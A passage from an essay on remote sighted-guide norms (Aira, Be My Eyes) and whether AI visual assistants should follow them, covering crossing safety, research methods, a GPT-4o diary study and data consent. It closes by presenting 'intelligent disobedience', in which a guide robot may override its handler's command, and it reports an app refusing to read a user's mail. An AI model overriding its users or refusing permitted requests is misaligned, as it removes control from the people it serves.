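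At 50 km/h, a car covers about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. If it was closer than that when the camera recorded it, it will reach the user before they can act on the warning. In the same time, a user walking at an ordinary pace covers just over 4 metres, more than the width of most traffic lanes. Someone who had not yet reached the car's lane when the guide spotted the car could end up stopping right in front of it.

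The guide probably wouldn't see the car 49 metres away in any case, because the camera points across the road and cars come from the sides. If the camera has an 80-degree view and the car's lane is 5 metres in front of the user, the car enters the picture when it is about 4 metres to one side, a third of a second before it passes them. Glasses may help a little. In 2017, Aira's agent operations manager recommended them for travel because they gave interpreters a better view than a phone.

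A user could instead point the camera along the road before crossing and ask whether anything was coming. This might work at one of Sauerburger's crossings where cars can be seen before they can be heard. But the guide would need to see far enough that no car still out of view could arrive during the 3.5-second delay or the crossing. The table gives the distances for a user who needs seven seconds to cross.

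| Speed of traffic | Distance a car covers in 3.5 seconds | Clear road needed in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 29 m | 88 m |
| 50 km/h | 49 m | 146 m |
| 80 km/h | 78 m | 233 m |

While the camera points left, a car can appear on the right. By the time the user has checked one side and turned to check the other, the guide's first answer would be out of date. A guide could honestly say, "I see no cars to the left as far as the bend", but the user couldn't treat this as permission to cross.

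A true description can mislead in the same way. When a driver stops to let the user cross, the guide may want to say, "A car has stopped for you." Troisi and Sauerburger warn that on roads with more than one lane in the same direction, the stopped car can hide the pedestrian from drivers in the next lane. The guide's statement could lead the user into that lane. If the user asks, the guide should say that one car has stopped in the near lane and that the guide can't see whether anything is coming in the next.

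Aira doesn't allow its interpreters to say whether any situation is safe. Its stated reason is that they aren't present and can't tell. The rule protects the company from lawsuits, but the delay and the camera's limits would justify it anyway.

The same delay matters much less for veering. A user walking 10 degrees off course drifts about 70 centimetres sideways in 3.5 seconds, which "left a bit" can correct. Without a correction, they would reach the far side of a 12-metre road about 2 metres off course, and might walk past the kerb ramp or into the side street. The distances to the kerb and to stationary obstacles also change only as fast as the user walks. These are the things Aira now lets users ask about, and a remote guide can report them in time.

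### The guide dog in the intersection

An interpreter whom Lee and colleagues call Chris found the silence rule one of the hardest parts of the job. Sometimes he saw users drift off course or get stuck in the middle of an intersection. Twice, he said, a guide dog had become confused and pulled its user into the middle of an intersection, with cars "screeching by them", and he couldn't say anything.

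Chris had been an interpreter for only about six weeks, so two incidents seem like a lot. But this is only his recollection, and the paper doesn't report how many crossings he had watched, what happened afterwards, or whether speaking up would have helped.

The reasons for silence don't apply well to the situation he described. The user had planned to cross straight from one kerb to the other, but the dog had led them elsewhere. They could presumably hear the cars, but they may not have known which way the nearest kerb was. Chris may have been able to see it, and a kerb doesn't move during the video delay. "Kerb's on your left, four steps" could have given the user information that hearing didn't.

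Speaking would also have been risky. The handler was already trying to listen to the traffic and manage the dog. The dog might also have turned because of a car that Chris couldn't see, in which case directions back to the original line would have been dangerous. That is a reason to tell users where the kerb is and let them choose the route, since "go left" would imply that the way was clear.

Under Aira's current rule, the user could ask, "Where's the kerb?" and Chris could answer. This helps a user who knows they are in trouble, but a user who is drifting towards moving traffic and thinks they are walking straight is unlikely to ask.

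The interpreter can largely solve this by asking at the kerb, "Do you want me to tell you if you veer, or stay quiet?" A user who asks to be told has made the request in advance, with time to think. Aira's advice allows users to request information about veering and does not require them to wait until they veer. Regular users could save their answer in their profile, as long as they can change it for a particular crossing.

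That leaves the user who asked for silence and is now in front of traffic. A passer-by would shout, and few people would blame them for ignoring the request. A remote guide has a worse view and a longer delay, so a guide's exception to the silence rule should be narrower. It should apply when the guide can see that the user has left the crossing or stopped in the road, and can name something fixed that would help, such as the nearest kerb or a traffic island. Neither Aira nor Guide Dogs NSW/ACT has published such an exception. Without one, a conscientious interpreter has to choose between breaking the rule and watching, as Chris did.

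A nervous interpreter could easily overuse the exception, since they might see an emergency in every slow crossing and start talking just when the user needed to listen. With a flat ban, the user at least knows what to expect. But interpreters already make harder judgements than whether somebody is standing in the middle of an intersection, and Aira could practise this one with them as part of the navigation certificate.

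### Stairs, buses and car parks

Guide Dogs NSW/ACT gives the same reason for silence on stairs and while boarding as at crossings: to avoid distractions that could affect the user's safety and decisions. The need to hear traffic mostly doesn't apply in these cases. On stairs, the user learns what they need from the cane, the railing and their feet, much as a person with an in-person guide learns it from the guide's arm. Talking is unlikely to improve on that and could make the user miss a step.

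The guide can be more useful before the user reaches the stairs. Saying "Stairs going down, about five steps ahead, with a rail on the right" lets the user find the rail and edge themselves. The guide has to say this early, as with any warning to someone who is walking.

Boarding is less clear. Suppose a user feels along the side of a train for the door but reaches the gap between two carriages. The user is moving slowly and the gap is stationary, so "stop, that's a gap" might prevent a fall onto the track. Under the Australian list, the instructor would already be silent. The rule might work better if it began once the user had found the door.

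In car parks, by contrast, the silence can last too long. A street crossing takes a few seconds, but the walk from a taxi to a shop's entrance may take a minute or more, with cars reversing on either side. Aira promotes its help with this part of a journey, which it calls "the last 50 feet", and its interpreters can describe details from the angle of travel to the position of the door handle. But its terms also require interpreters to stay as quiet as possible in car parks unless the user asks for information.

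The user can settle this by asking for directions before setting off. The interpreter might then say, "The entrance is straight ahead, about thirty steps, past two rows of cars," stay quiet while the user walks to the end of the first row, and give the next direction when the user stops.

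## How the norms can be drawn out of guides and users

Skilled people do many things they never mention, often because these no longer feel like decisions. When the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues asked fire commanders in the 1980s how they made decisions at a fire, one commander said he couldn't remember ever making a decision.

Guides also leave some norms unstated. For *Iterative Design and Prototyping of Computer Vision Mediated Remote Sighted Assistance*, Xie, Reddie and colleagues (2021) showed the most senior person managing Aira's interpreting service a mock-up of a new screen for interpreters, with lines marking five and ten feet in front of the user. She objected that interpreters try to look 30 to 60 feet ahead, because they need time to take in what they see and put it into words. At an ordinary walking pace, 30 feet gives them seven or eight seconds. An AI agent could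 use this rule about distance, which she stated because the mock-up had got it wrong.

An invented incident helps to compare the ways of collecting such norms. A user with a cane is walking to a café with an interpreter on the line when he veers right, towards a row of parked bicycles on the pavement. The interpreter watches for a second or two, then says, "Bikes on your right, come left a little," and he does. A developer who wants an AI agent to do the same needs to know why she waited, why she spoke, and when she would have kept quiet.

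### Manuals and policies

Written rules are the easiest material to collect, and a company can't easily deny them. The developer would learn from Aira's policy that the interpreter needs a navigation certificate before she may say "come left a little", and from Aira's terms that the user is responsible for his own safety. The developer would also find general advice to say "on your right" rather than "over there", but none of these sources explains the two seconds of silence.

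Sometimes there is little existing guidance to collect. Perkins School for the Blind's *Be My Eyes volunteers* is a set of tips by Veronica Lewis, a Be My Eyes user whose brother signed up as a volunteer. They looked for guidance on how to help and found none, so Lewis wrote her own. She asks volunteers to repeat the request back, in case they have heard "parachute" instead of "pair of shoes", and to read labels word for word, because a paraphrase may leave out the line that matters. Be My Eyes has its own advice for volunteers, but Lewis's tips include reasons that only a user would think of. However, they are one person's view, mostly about reading, finding and matching things, and would be little help with the bicycles.

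### Interviews coded by theme

After interviewing the manager, Xie and colleagues spent an hour with each of 12 interpreters who had at least a year's experience, asking about mock-ups of five situations, such as crossing a car park. Two researchers separately labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels. The whole team then agreed on 15 themes under five broad headings, one of which was staying ahead of the user.

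Interviews like these are a good way to learn the reasons behind what interpreters do. The manager said that users mostly need to know that there is an obstacle and how far away it is. What it is matters less, and extra words compete with the sounds a blind person travels by. One interpreter tended not to mention oncoming pedestrians, because most of them step aside. Others worried about the belts that mark out airport queues, because a cane passes underneath and the user thinks the way is clear. An analyst could combine these remarks into a plausible rule that the interpreter should mention the bicycles, because they won't move aside and their handlebars stick out above the sweep of a cane. But this rule would be the analyst's own inference, unconfirmed by any interpreter.

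Themes can also be too general to use as specifications. Lee and colleagues concluded that adaptability is an interpreter's most important asset, and that interpreters make "snap decisions" about which information comes first. Both are probably true, but nobody can test an AI agent for adaptability without knowing what it should adapt to.

A theme can also hide a disagreement. Xie and colleagues' mock-ups included software that would pick out airport staff in the video. Five interpreters thought it would be useful when a user needs help from staff. Another said that many users call Aira to avoid dealing with staff, and that these users think an interpreter who has to find staff lacks skill. A developer who saw only the heading "staff recognition" would learn that interpreters care about the subject, but not that they disagree about it.

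### Questioning about one hard case

Klein's group developed the critical decision method to get past general answers. The interviewer takes a single past incident and goes through it several times:

1. The interpreter chooses a case in which their own judgement made a difference, and tells it from beginning to end.
2. The interviewer tells it back. Together they work out a timeline and mark the points where the interpreter could have acted differently.
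3. At each point, the interviewer asks what the interpreter saw and heard, what they expected to happen and what else they considered doing.
4. The interviewer then changes the facts. What if the user had had a guide dog? What would a new interpreter have missed?

If asked about the bicycles in this way, the interpreter might explain that some cane users follow an edge on purpose to keep their bearings, so she waited to see whether he was doing that. She might add that she spoke when she noticed the handlebars, and that if he had been working with a dog, she would have given it longer to steer round them. A developer can write down conditions like these and test an agent against them.

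The method depends on memory, and people tend to give tidier reasons afterwards than they had at the time. An interpreter who takes dozens of calls a week may have forgotten the bicycles. People remember the alarming cases, so a collection of remembered cases would mostly show exceptions rather than ordinary practice.

Still, it would have suited Chris's two cases of a guide dog in the middle of an intersection, because step 3 would have shown whether he could see the nearest kerb.

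### Recordings, diaries and panels

Recordings show what a guide said and when, which no interview can. Rudaz and colleagues analyzed recordings closely and noticed that the Be My Eyes volunteer used the blind woman's hand to mark the spot under the camera, which the volunteer might never have mentioned in an interview. A recording of the walk might show that the user's cane touched a wheel just before the interpreter spoke, and that he had already begun to turn. It couldn't show whether she was waiting on purpose or looking at her map. The best way to find out would be to play her the recording soon afterwards and ask her about those two seconds.

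Recordings also show what guides commonly do, which may not be good practice, so somebody has to judge the quality of the calls. Researchers have found Be My Eyes volunteers unreliable at giving directions, and an agent that copied their most frequent phrases would learn some bad habits.

In a diary study, users record events soon after they happen, in places where researchers couldn't follow them. The man might note that the interpreter steered him past some bicycles and that he would rather have found them with his cane, a preference he was too polite to mention on the call. But if she had said nothing and he had missed the handlebars by a few centimetres, he wouldn't have known to record it.

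Blind users on a panel can judge the same case differently. Experienced cane users might want the guide to let them find the bicycles with the cane, while someone who lost their sight last year might want an earlier warning. But anyone who has read "he veered towards parked bicycles" already knows more than the user did during the call. Researchers could therefore play the panel only the sound of the call, ask for a verdict, then describe the scene and ask again. If the second verdict is much worse than the first, the guide sounded helpful but was not, a failure that users' ratings miss. Even then, people in a quiet room may accept more talk than they would on a busy street.

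### Two weeks with a GPT-4o app

Researchers can correct a diary's main weakness by checking the entries against the pictures. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues at Cornell University did this in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. Twenty blind and low-vision people, aged 19 to 75, each used an app called VisionPal for two weeks between October and December 2024. The researchers built their own app because commercial ones don't let outsiders collect data, and they modeled it on Microsoft's Seeing AI. It ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

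The user took a photo, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about it. Afterwards, they received a short survey about how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the information, where they were and what they had wanted to know. The study produced 551 entries, 446 with a completed survey.

About 92% of the descriptions contained nothing false. In 375 entries, users went on to ask a total of 626 questions, and the researchers judged that the photo held enough information to answer 549 of them.

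| What the app did with an answerable question | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 311 | 56.6% |
| Answered in part, with nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Mixed correct and false information | 43 | 7.8% |
| Answered wrongly | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
| Failed for technical reasons | 18 | 3.3% |

The two rows with false information add up to 122 replies, which is 22.2% of the questions and 26% of the 468 that the app answered.

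Reading text was the most common request, and the app's answers to it were the least reliable. Of 156 such questions, the app gave false information in answer to 54, such as a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. It did best on questions about features such as colour, answering 77.1% correctly.

Users nevertheless rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 on average and their trust at 3.76, where 4 meant "trustworthy". This is partly because they rated the whole entry, including the description, which was usually right, and partly because low ratings came mostly from people who had some way of noticing the mistake. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, and the app detected none. He gave a low trust rating because a friend with him could see the mould. If he had been alone, he might well have eaten the cheese and rated the answer highly.

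One woman gradually stopped checking the app's answers as she came to trust it more. That was reasonable for descriptions of a room but would be dangerous for medicine labels, and she could not have learned the difference from the way the app answered.

The figures come from a general-purpose model with almost no guidance. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep its first description to one sentence and make it useful to a blind person, but gave it no instructions for the rest of the conversation. Better instructions might have made it express doubt more often, but would probably have improved its reading of small print less. The participants were all experienced users of such apps, and they knew that researchers would see their entries. The researchers had also told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone.

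About two thirds of the diary entries came from people's homes, and only about 2.5% of users' goals concerned getting around, so a diary study of this kind would probably not include the parked bicycles.

### Where the nine behaviours come from

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues concluded that describing a picture and assisting a person are different skills. They called the second the "visual assistant" skill and divided it into nine behaviours, noting whether each was based on their own findings, earlier research or both.

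| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral factual communication | State facts, and leave out mood and opinion unless asked | Diary study, research on interpreters |
| Adaptive communication protocols | Agree early on the level of detail, vocabulary and signals | Diary study, research on interpreters |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Ask for the goal, restate it and keep to what serves it | Diary study, research on interpreters and AI tools |
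| Content quality guidance | Explain how to move the camera or the object | Diary study, an experiment with untrained guides |
| Comprehensive information provision | Offer a best guess with a caveat instead of leaving things out | Diary study |
| Contextual self-awareness | Supplement the user's own abilities and adapt to the situation | Diary study, research on interpreters |
| Privacy protection | Point out private information in view and help keep it out of the picture | Earlier research |
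| Transparent uncertainty handling | State how sure it is | Diary study, earlier research on remote assistance |
| Graceful hand-off | Admit when a task is beyond it and point to other help | Research on interpreters |

The five behaviours marked "research on interpreters" have some basis in guides' practice, but it is narrow. For all five, the researchers cite the same 2020 paper on the interpreters' profession by Lee, Reddie and colleagues, so one research group's account of one profession stands for guides in general.

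Seven behaviours come from the diary study, so they largely reflect what users wanted. One participant called it "manipulative" when the app described a setting as warm, because she wanted to decide for herself how to feel. Another wished the app would say what something "probably" was when it couldn't be certain. A third wanted it to begin by asking him what to focus on. Several participants took Be My Eyes volunteers as their model, so these wishes partly reflect what guides do, as users remember it.

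Privacy protection is the behaviour that draws most on the researchers and the literature they cite. The participants' experience was partly evidence against it. The app refused to read one man's mail but read another man a letter with details of his salary, and the researchers describe such refusals as a barrier for blind people, who may have no other private way to read their mail. In their compromise, the assistant mentions that an address is in view and lets the user decide.

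The sample replies, which the researchers also wrote, are less convincing than the behaviours. In the example of a best guess with a caveat, the assistant says that something looks like a chocolate cake and asks the user to check the label for allergens. A blind user is probably asking because they can't read the label, and a guide would offer to read it. In the hand-off example, the assistant tells the user to consult a specialist or look for the manual online. An Aira interpreter can search the web during a call, so she would more likely look for the manual herself. If some users think less of an interpreter who sends them to airport staff, they are unlikely to think better of an assistant that refers them elsewhere more quickly.

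None of the nine norms covers warning someone about a hazard, interrupting them, or staying quiet while they cross a road. People who photograph their post and their dinner seldom need any of these. The list is a good start for a photo app's specification, but an agent that followed all nine could still fail to warn the man before he walked into the handlebars.

### Who decides when they disagree

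Suppose the interpreter would warn the man about the bicycles, a mobility instructor would let him find them with his cane, and the man finds the warnings irritating. Each of them knows something the others don't. The instructor knows how often a cane misses a handlebar, the interpreter knows how well she could see the handlebars on the video, and the man knows how much an interruption disrupts him.

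Questions of fact should go to whoever has the best evidence. Remote guides can't see cars in time during street crossings, and a unanimous vote by a panel of users for a running commentary wouldn't change that. What a person wants from a call is up to that person, provided they know the risk. A panel can set the default for people who haven't stated a preference. If 70% of its members want to hear about bicycles, the agent should mention bicycles to a new user until that user asks it to stop.

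Be My Eyes (2024) reported that feedback from 19,000 blind testers had persuaded OpenAI to let its model describe people's faces more fully. OpenAI had presumably been cautious to protect privacy, but sighted people can see the faces around them without asking permission. Be My Eyes also stated that the blind members of its board have the final say over how it uses data for AI training. This gives blind people control over an important decision, but a few board members can't know how much detail a million users want to hear.

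Studies often contain no such disagreement because the researchers asked only one side. Dove, Fernando and colleagues interviewed 11 American mobility instructors for *Digital Technologies In Orientation And Mobility Instruction* (2022) and deliberately left out their clients' experiences. Xie and colleagues interviewed only Aira staff, and acknowledged that users should also take part in the design. If instructors agree that students should find obstacles with the cane, this may be a professional norm that many students resent.

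### Samples that come through a company

Researchers often recruit guides and users through companies, because the companies have the lists. Aira's manager gave Xie and colleagues their first interview and then invited the interpreters, who took part unpaid. Interpreters who had quit, or who thought the rules were wrong and didn't want their manager to know, were unlikely to take part. Xie and colleagues warned that their participants might be alike in ways the researchers "do not intend or even understand". The same objection applies to Lee and colleagues' interviews.

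Current staff have little reason to misreport how far ahead they look, but they have more reason to be discreet about how often they break the silence rule. Former interpreters would be better sources on that.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recruited through the LightHouse for the Blind, a charity in San Francisco, without involving the companies, but still had no beginners among their participants. People who have recently lost their sight, or who tried such an app once and gave up, might want quite different things from it, and researchers would have to look for them through eye clinics and rehabilitation services.

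### Recorded calls as data

Be My Eyes and Aira both have recordings that would show what guides do, and both have supplied some to AI companies. The two services ask for consent in different ways.

Under Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since September, the company records calls with volunteers and keeps the recordings indefinitely unless a blind or low-vision user asks it to delete them. It may license the recordings to other organisations, including for AI training, and may be paid for them. Users who object must opt out by email. Microsoft has already received some of the recordings. According to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Partners With Microsoft To Help Train AI Models*, the recordings show users with volunteers and include what people say, so the data contains the guides' side of the conversation.

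Be My Eyes removes identifying details from the files, but warns that it can't remove everything people say or show on camera. It can't recall a recording it has already shared, although the recipient must agree to keep it confidential and destroy it after use. The company gives stronger protection to photos and questions sent to Be My AI, which it doesn't use to train AI models and deletes after 60 days.

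Opting out protects only people who know there is something to opt out of. Be My Eyes also advises users not to show their post, bank details or medicines on a call. This advice is hard to follow for people who call to have things read to them, and in the Cornell diary study 91 of the 551 entries contained sensitive material. Be My Eyes claims in its policy that users who deliberately show sensitive information on a call have "manifestly made public" that information, a phrase from data protection law. Most people who hold up a prescription for one volunteer to read would not expect that to count as making it public.

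Users who join Aira's Build AI programme agree to share recordings of their calls in return for free minutes, which the AI companies paid for when the programme began. Aira's *Your Build AI Questions—Answered* explained at that time that members could withhold any call within 72 hours, and that Aira itself held back calls with medical, financial or identifying information. It did not name the AI companies. Double Tap's *AI with a Human Touch* reported in June 2026 that Aira had relaunched the programme with Google DeepMind, that Aira reviews every session, and that members were getting 30 free minutes. The programme still excludes the UK because of data privacy rules.

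In Aira's *ToS Build AI*, an earlier version of the terms, the company told members that information they had already provided would "likely be deployed" even if they opted out. But Aira has kept at least one promise that works to its disadvantage. At an event recorded in the National Federation of the Blind's *Google and Aira announce an AI visual interpretation pilot*, a speaker explained that Aira can't use its recordings from before Build AI because it had promised users not to share them with third parties.

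Asking for consent in this way affects what researchers can learn about norms from the recordings. Under the original rules, Aira left out calls about prescriptions and bank statements, as well as calls that a business or public body had paid for, which include many from airports. These are some of the calls in which a guide's care matters most, and the shared recordings include few of them. The free minutes may also make callers more patient with long answers. Researchers who need the missing calls could ask the people involved for permission one call at a time, or have guides and users act out similar calls with an invented prescription.

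The recordings also include the guides. Be My Eyes lets blind and low-vision users have their videos deleted, but volunteers can have only their non-video data deleted, even though a study of norms would focus on the volunteers' voices and judgement. A researcher who wants to know why a guide waited two seconds has to ask the guide anyway, and can ask for consent at the same time.

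## Whether an AI agent should follow the same norms

Guides' norms belong in an AI agent's specification only if they suit an AI as well as they suit a person. The argument for transferring them has three premises:

1. The norms serve users well.
2. They do so for reasons that also hold when the guide is an AI.
3. An AI can follow them.

The argument that an AI agent should follow the same norms can succeed for one norm and fail for another. If interpreters turn out to be wrong about what blind people want to know about colour, an agent should still mention an open cupboard door.

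### The standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the most general version of the argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject the common view that an AI system should do whatever best satisfies people's preferences. Preferences change, vary with the context and are often incomplete, as when someone has no settled view about which of two flats is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each system to the standards of its social role, such as assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

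They point out that developers partly do this already. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they favour. These raters apply a standard when they judge whether a reply is helpful or truthful, and are rarely saying what they want for themselves. A sighted rater who marks down "over there" in a reply to a blind user is applying a standard for guiding, which skilled guides and blind users know much better than the average rater.

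Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also outline what a good assistant does. It doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a preference from one context holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person choose without pretending to know which option is best. Good interpreters do both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow the assistant to put a person's deeper values ahead of an immediate request, which is riskier for blind users. An assistant that acted on what it took to be their values could end up getting them to do things its way, as some relatives do.

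One objection is that existing practice may be bad. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the norms of human relationships carry over to AI, and stresses that a norm isn't desirable just because people hold it. Doctors' norms, for example, were once highly paternalistic and have since moved towards shared decisions. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations and not their flaws, and adds that training on ratings can average away contested judgements. That would be a serious problem for remote visual assistance if most of the raters were sighted.

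Role-based alignment can meet this objection, because people can use the ideal of a role to criticise how it is currently performed. On this view, interpreters' habits are evidence about the standard, and users can dispute them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly asks developers to justify the standards for a model's role through fair deliberation among the people affected.

People may still fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms people would hypothetically agree to, and that where a system has little effect on others, each party can have its own version. The first reply is weaker, because someone has to guess what blind users would agree to, and at most companies that person will probably be sighted. The second works well for guiding, since one user's long descriptions don't harm a user who prefers short ones, but user settings can't resolve a dispute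 with a bystander who doesn't want the assistant to describe their face.

### What people born blind know about colour

An interpreter whom Lee and colleagues call Stella chose between describing colour and shape based on how long a caller had been blind, because she thought colour was "not as applicable" to someone blind from birth. Her rule is a good test of whether a guide's norm serves users well, because it depends on a factual claim that researchers have studied.

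The claim is largely wrong. The National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021) reports that researchers found people born blind understand, much as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that they could also make such inferences about completely new objects, and that their knowledge almost certainly comes from language. Interest in this goes back at least to 1978, when Gloria Marmor asked people to rank 36 cards with pairs of colour words by similarity, as The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* recounts. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green.

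Some evidence favours Stella. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites an experiment in which blind participants didn't use colour to sort fruit and vegetables into groups, although most could name the items' colours. People can evidently know an object's colour without finding it important.

What a guide should mention also depends on what the caller already knows. Blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, and of objects such as stop signs whose colour has a function, than about those of other manufactured objects, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*. A caller born blind can therefore guess that a banana is yellow but not that a shirt is green, so callers need a guide to mention colours more when those colours are arbitrary.

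Blind people also live among sighted people who judge them by their clothes. A parent writing for the National Federation of the Blind checked her small son's outfits carefully because people would assume she didn't know if they clashed. National Braille Press advises parents to teach blind children which colours go together because this will matter more when they choose their own clothes. Professional video describers follow nearly the opposite rule from Stella's. DCMP, an American service for accessible video, recommends mentioning colours because most visually impaired people have learned what colour things usually are.

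In the National Federation of the Blind's *What Color Is The Sun?*, a blind writer acknowledges that some people aren't interested in colour. She describes herself as totally blind since birth, but she could see "blobs of color" before she lost her right eye to glaucoma. Stella's rule would have misjudged her, because how long someone has been blind doesn't reliably show whether they have seen colour.

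A developer should therefore keep Stella's aim of making descriptions meaningful but drop her shortcut. An agent can say "the green shirt" as quickly as "the cotton shirt", and users who don't care about colour can turn colour descriptions off. Another interpreter, Ginger, had a better method. While describing a genetics diagram, she compared its parts to macaroni and angel hair spaghetti. When she compared one part to a sewing needle, the caller said she loved sewing, so Ginger switched to pin cushions and thimbles. Ginger learned from the caller herself what was familiar to her by touch, instead of inferring it from a profile as Stella had.

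### Sorting norms by their reasons

Even a norm that serves users well may exist for a reason that doesn't apply to an AI. Some norms compensate for human limits, such as slow speech or tiredness. Others protect the user's interests, shield the company from liability, or are courtesies between people. Many norms exist for more than one of these reasons, and an AI agent should follow a norm if any reason that still applies is strong enough.

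| Norm | Why human guides have it | What an AI agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Mention safety first, then directions, then surroundings | Guides think and speak at a limited speed; users hear one thing at a time | Keep it |
| Ask for a moment to get one's bearings | Guides need time to study the map and video | Drop it if the agent can do this instantly |
| Pass the call to a colleague who knows the subject | Each guide knows only some subjects | Pass the call to a person when the agent can't see or judge well enough |
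| Give no opinion unless asked | Users should form their own | Keep it |
| Never say that a situation is safe | Fear of lawsuits; delay and a narrow view | Keep it while the view is poor |
| Don't talk over other people | Courtesy to bystanders | Keep it |
| Don't ask how much a caller can see | Courtesy between strangers | Offer an optional setting |

Lee and colleagues explain that interpreters use the order of priority to cope with their limited speed. An AI might recognise everything in a hotel lobby in a fraction of a second, but the user still needs time to listen to the description, so the order remains useful.

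Liability alone is a poor reason for an agent to follow a norm. One test is whether users would still want the norm if nobody could sue. They probably would want an agent with a narrow, delayed view to avoid saying that a road is safe, but they would not want it to refuse to read a medicine label.

Better sensors could change some norms. Suppose a user's glasses had cameras facing sideways and a processor that detected cars almost instantly. The agent would need half a second to say "stop", and the user a second to react. A car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in that time, compared with 49 metres when a remote guide gives the warning. The silence rule is based on the guide seeing little traffic and seeing it late, which would be much less true of this agent. But speech would still make it harder for the user to listen, so the agent should give at most a one-word warning.

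Norms of courtesy towards the guide largely stop applying when the guide is an AI. Lee and colleagues report that many blind people worry about burdening their families, and that some call Aira while out with friends to avoid asking them for help. With an AI, a user can ask the same question twenty times without embarrassment or trying anyone's patience, so the agent has no reason to hurry the user to finish a conversation. Courtesy to bystanders still matters, because an artificial voice annoys a friend at dinner as much as a human voice does.

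Earp and colleagues describe a user's relationship with an AI as layered, because a provider controls the system and may profit from frequent use, even when this makes the user dependent. Aira already has this incentive because it sells minutes, but at $1.30 a minute, a caller has a good reason to learn a route. A free assistant removes that reason. Deference leaves the choice to the user, so a provider that respects it would let people ask the assistant to help them practise.

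### One habit for a million users

Stella's rule about colour affected only her own callers. The same rule in a popular assistant would affect everyone born blind who used it, and they couldn't call back and get someone else.

Variety among guides also protects users from mistakes. Suppose each guide misses a hazard one time in ten. If two guides' mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. A user who asks the same AI model twice may get the same mistake twice, so the risk could stay close to one in ten. An agent should therefore send a user who wants a second opinion to a person, or at least to a different model.

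The same uniformity makes opinions riskier. *Opportunities for Human-AI Collaboration in Remote Sighted Assistance* (Lee, Yu and colleagues) cites research showing that users trust volunteers' subjective information too much, whereas Aira trains its interpreters not to give any. Users nevertheless want some opinions from an AI. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of the 14 Be My AI users interviewed used it, when it was based on OpenAI's GPT-4, for fashion advice. Volunteers' tastes differ, but if everyone asks the same model, many blind people could end up dressing to a single taste. The model should give the reason for its advice, for example that both patterns are bold, so that users can disagree.

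Human norms also change gradually, as guides and users try different things. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a model trained on people's ratings works from a snapshot of their preferences, while the users and the world keep changing. A model trained on Aira's 2018 rules would have refused to say "left a bit" to someone crossing a road, even on request, though Aira's interpreters may now say it.

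A provider can also change an AI's habits too abruptly. Earp and colleagues describe how Replika, a companion app, stopped returning users' sexual advances after an update, which distressed some users. With a visual assistant, the danger would be physical. If one version warns of every step and the next does so only on request, a user who has learned that silence means level ground may fall. An AI agent therefore needs a norm of announcing changes in its own habits, which human guides hardly need.

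### When users stop checking

Users may check an assistant's answers less as they come to trust it, as one woman in the Cornell diary study of GPT-4o did. This can cancel out an improvement in the technology.

Suppose an assistant misreads one label in ten, and the user checks nine labels out of ten and catches every mistake among them. One label in a hundred will mislead the user. A new model then misreads only one label in fifty, which impresses the user enough that they stop checking. Although the new model makes a fifth as many mistakes, two labels in a hundred will now mislead them.

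Saying "I'm not sure" doesn't solve this, because the most dangerous mistakes are those the assistant makes confidently. An agent also needs a norm of suggesting a second check, even when it is confident, if a mistake would be serious and hard for the user to notice. This would apply to the dose on a medicine box but not to the flavour of a tin of soup. If the agent suggested checking everything, users would soon ignore the suggestions.

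### Norms an AI can't yet follow

The remaining premise is that an AI can follow the norms, which depends on the product and the date. Six of Xie and colleagues' 14 participants said that Be My AI was inadequate for controls such as thermostat dials. It could recognise a thermostat on the wall without giving its temperature setting or explaining how to change it. One woman instead called a Be My Eyes volunteer, who told her the thermostat looked like it was set at 69 and asked, "What do you want?" She said 71, and he watched the dial while she turned it.

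Asking that volunteer's question is an easy norm for an AI to follow. Be My AI couldn't watch the dial because it worked from photos, but newer assistants use live video. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) also suggests that models can infer a good deal from the name of a role. It tested five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that short prompts assigning roles such as "mother" and "principal" did better than lists of principles on safety benchmarks. The choice of role would matter here, because many blind adults call a stranger precisely to avoid the kind of care a mother gives.

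An agent that can't follow a norm for a task should not do the task anyway. For example, an agent that can't track a moving dial should say so and suggest calling a volunteer.

### The guide dog's refusal

A guide dog normally does as its handler says, but it learns to refuse a dangerous command. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of a handler who tells the dog to go forward when a vehicle is close, and the dog won't move. Mirsky thinks that AI systems should also be capable of such "intelligent disobedience", and sets out five steps from earlier work with Peter Stone. A guide robot whose handler asks it to turn left might go through them like this:

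1. It has a standing goal, which is to keep the handler safe.
2. It works out the handler's immediate goal, such as reaching a pharmacy.
3. It infers the handler's plan, which is to turn left and cross at the next junction.
4. It checks the plan against both goals and finds that the handler can't cross that junction safely.
5. It proposes another route, asks what the handler wants or, if necessary, overrides the command.

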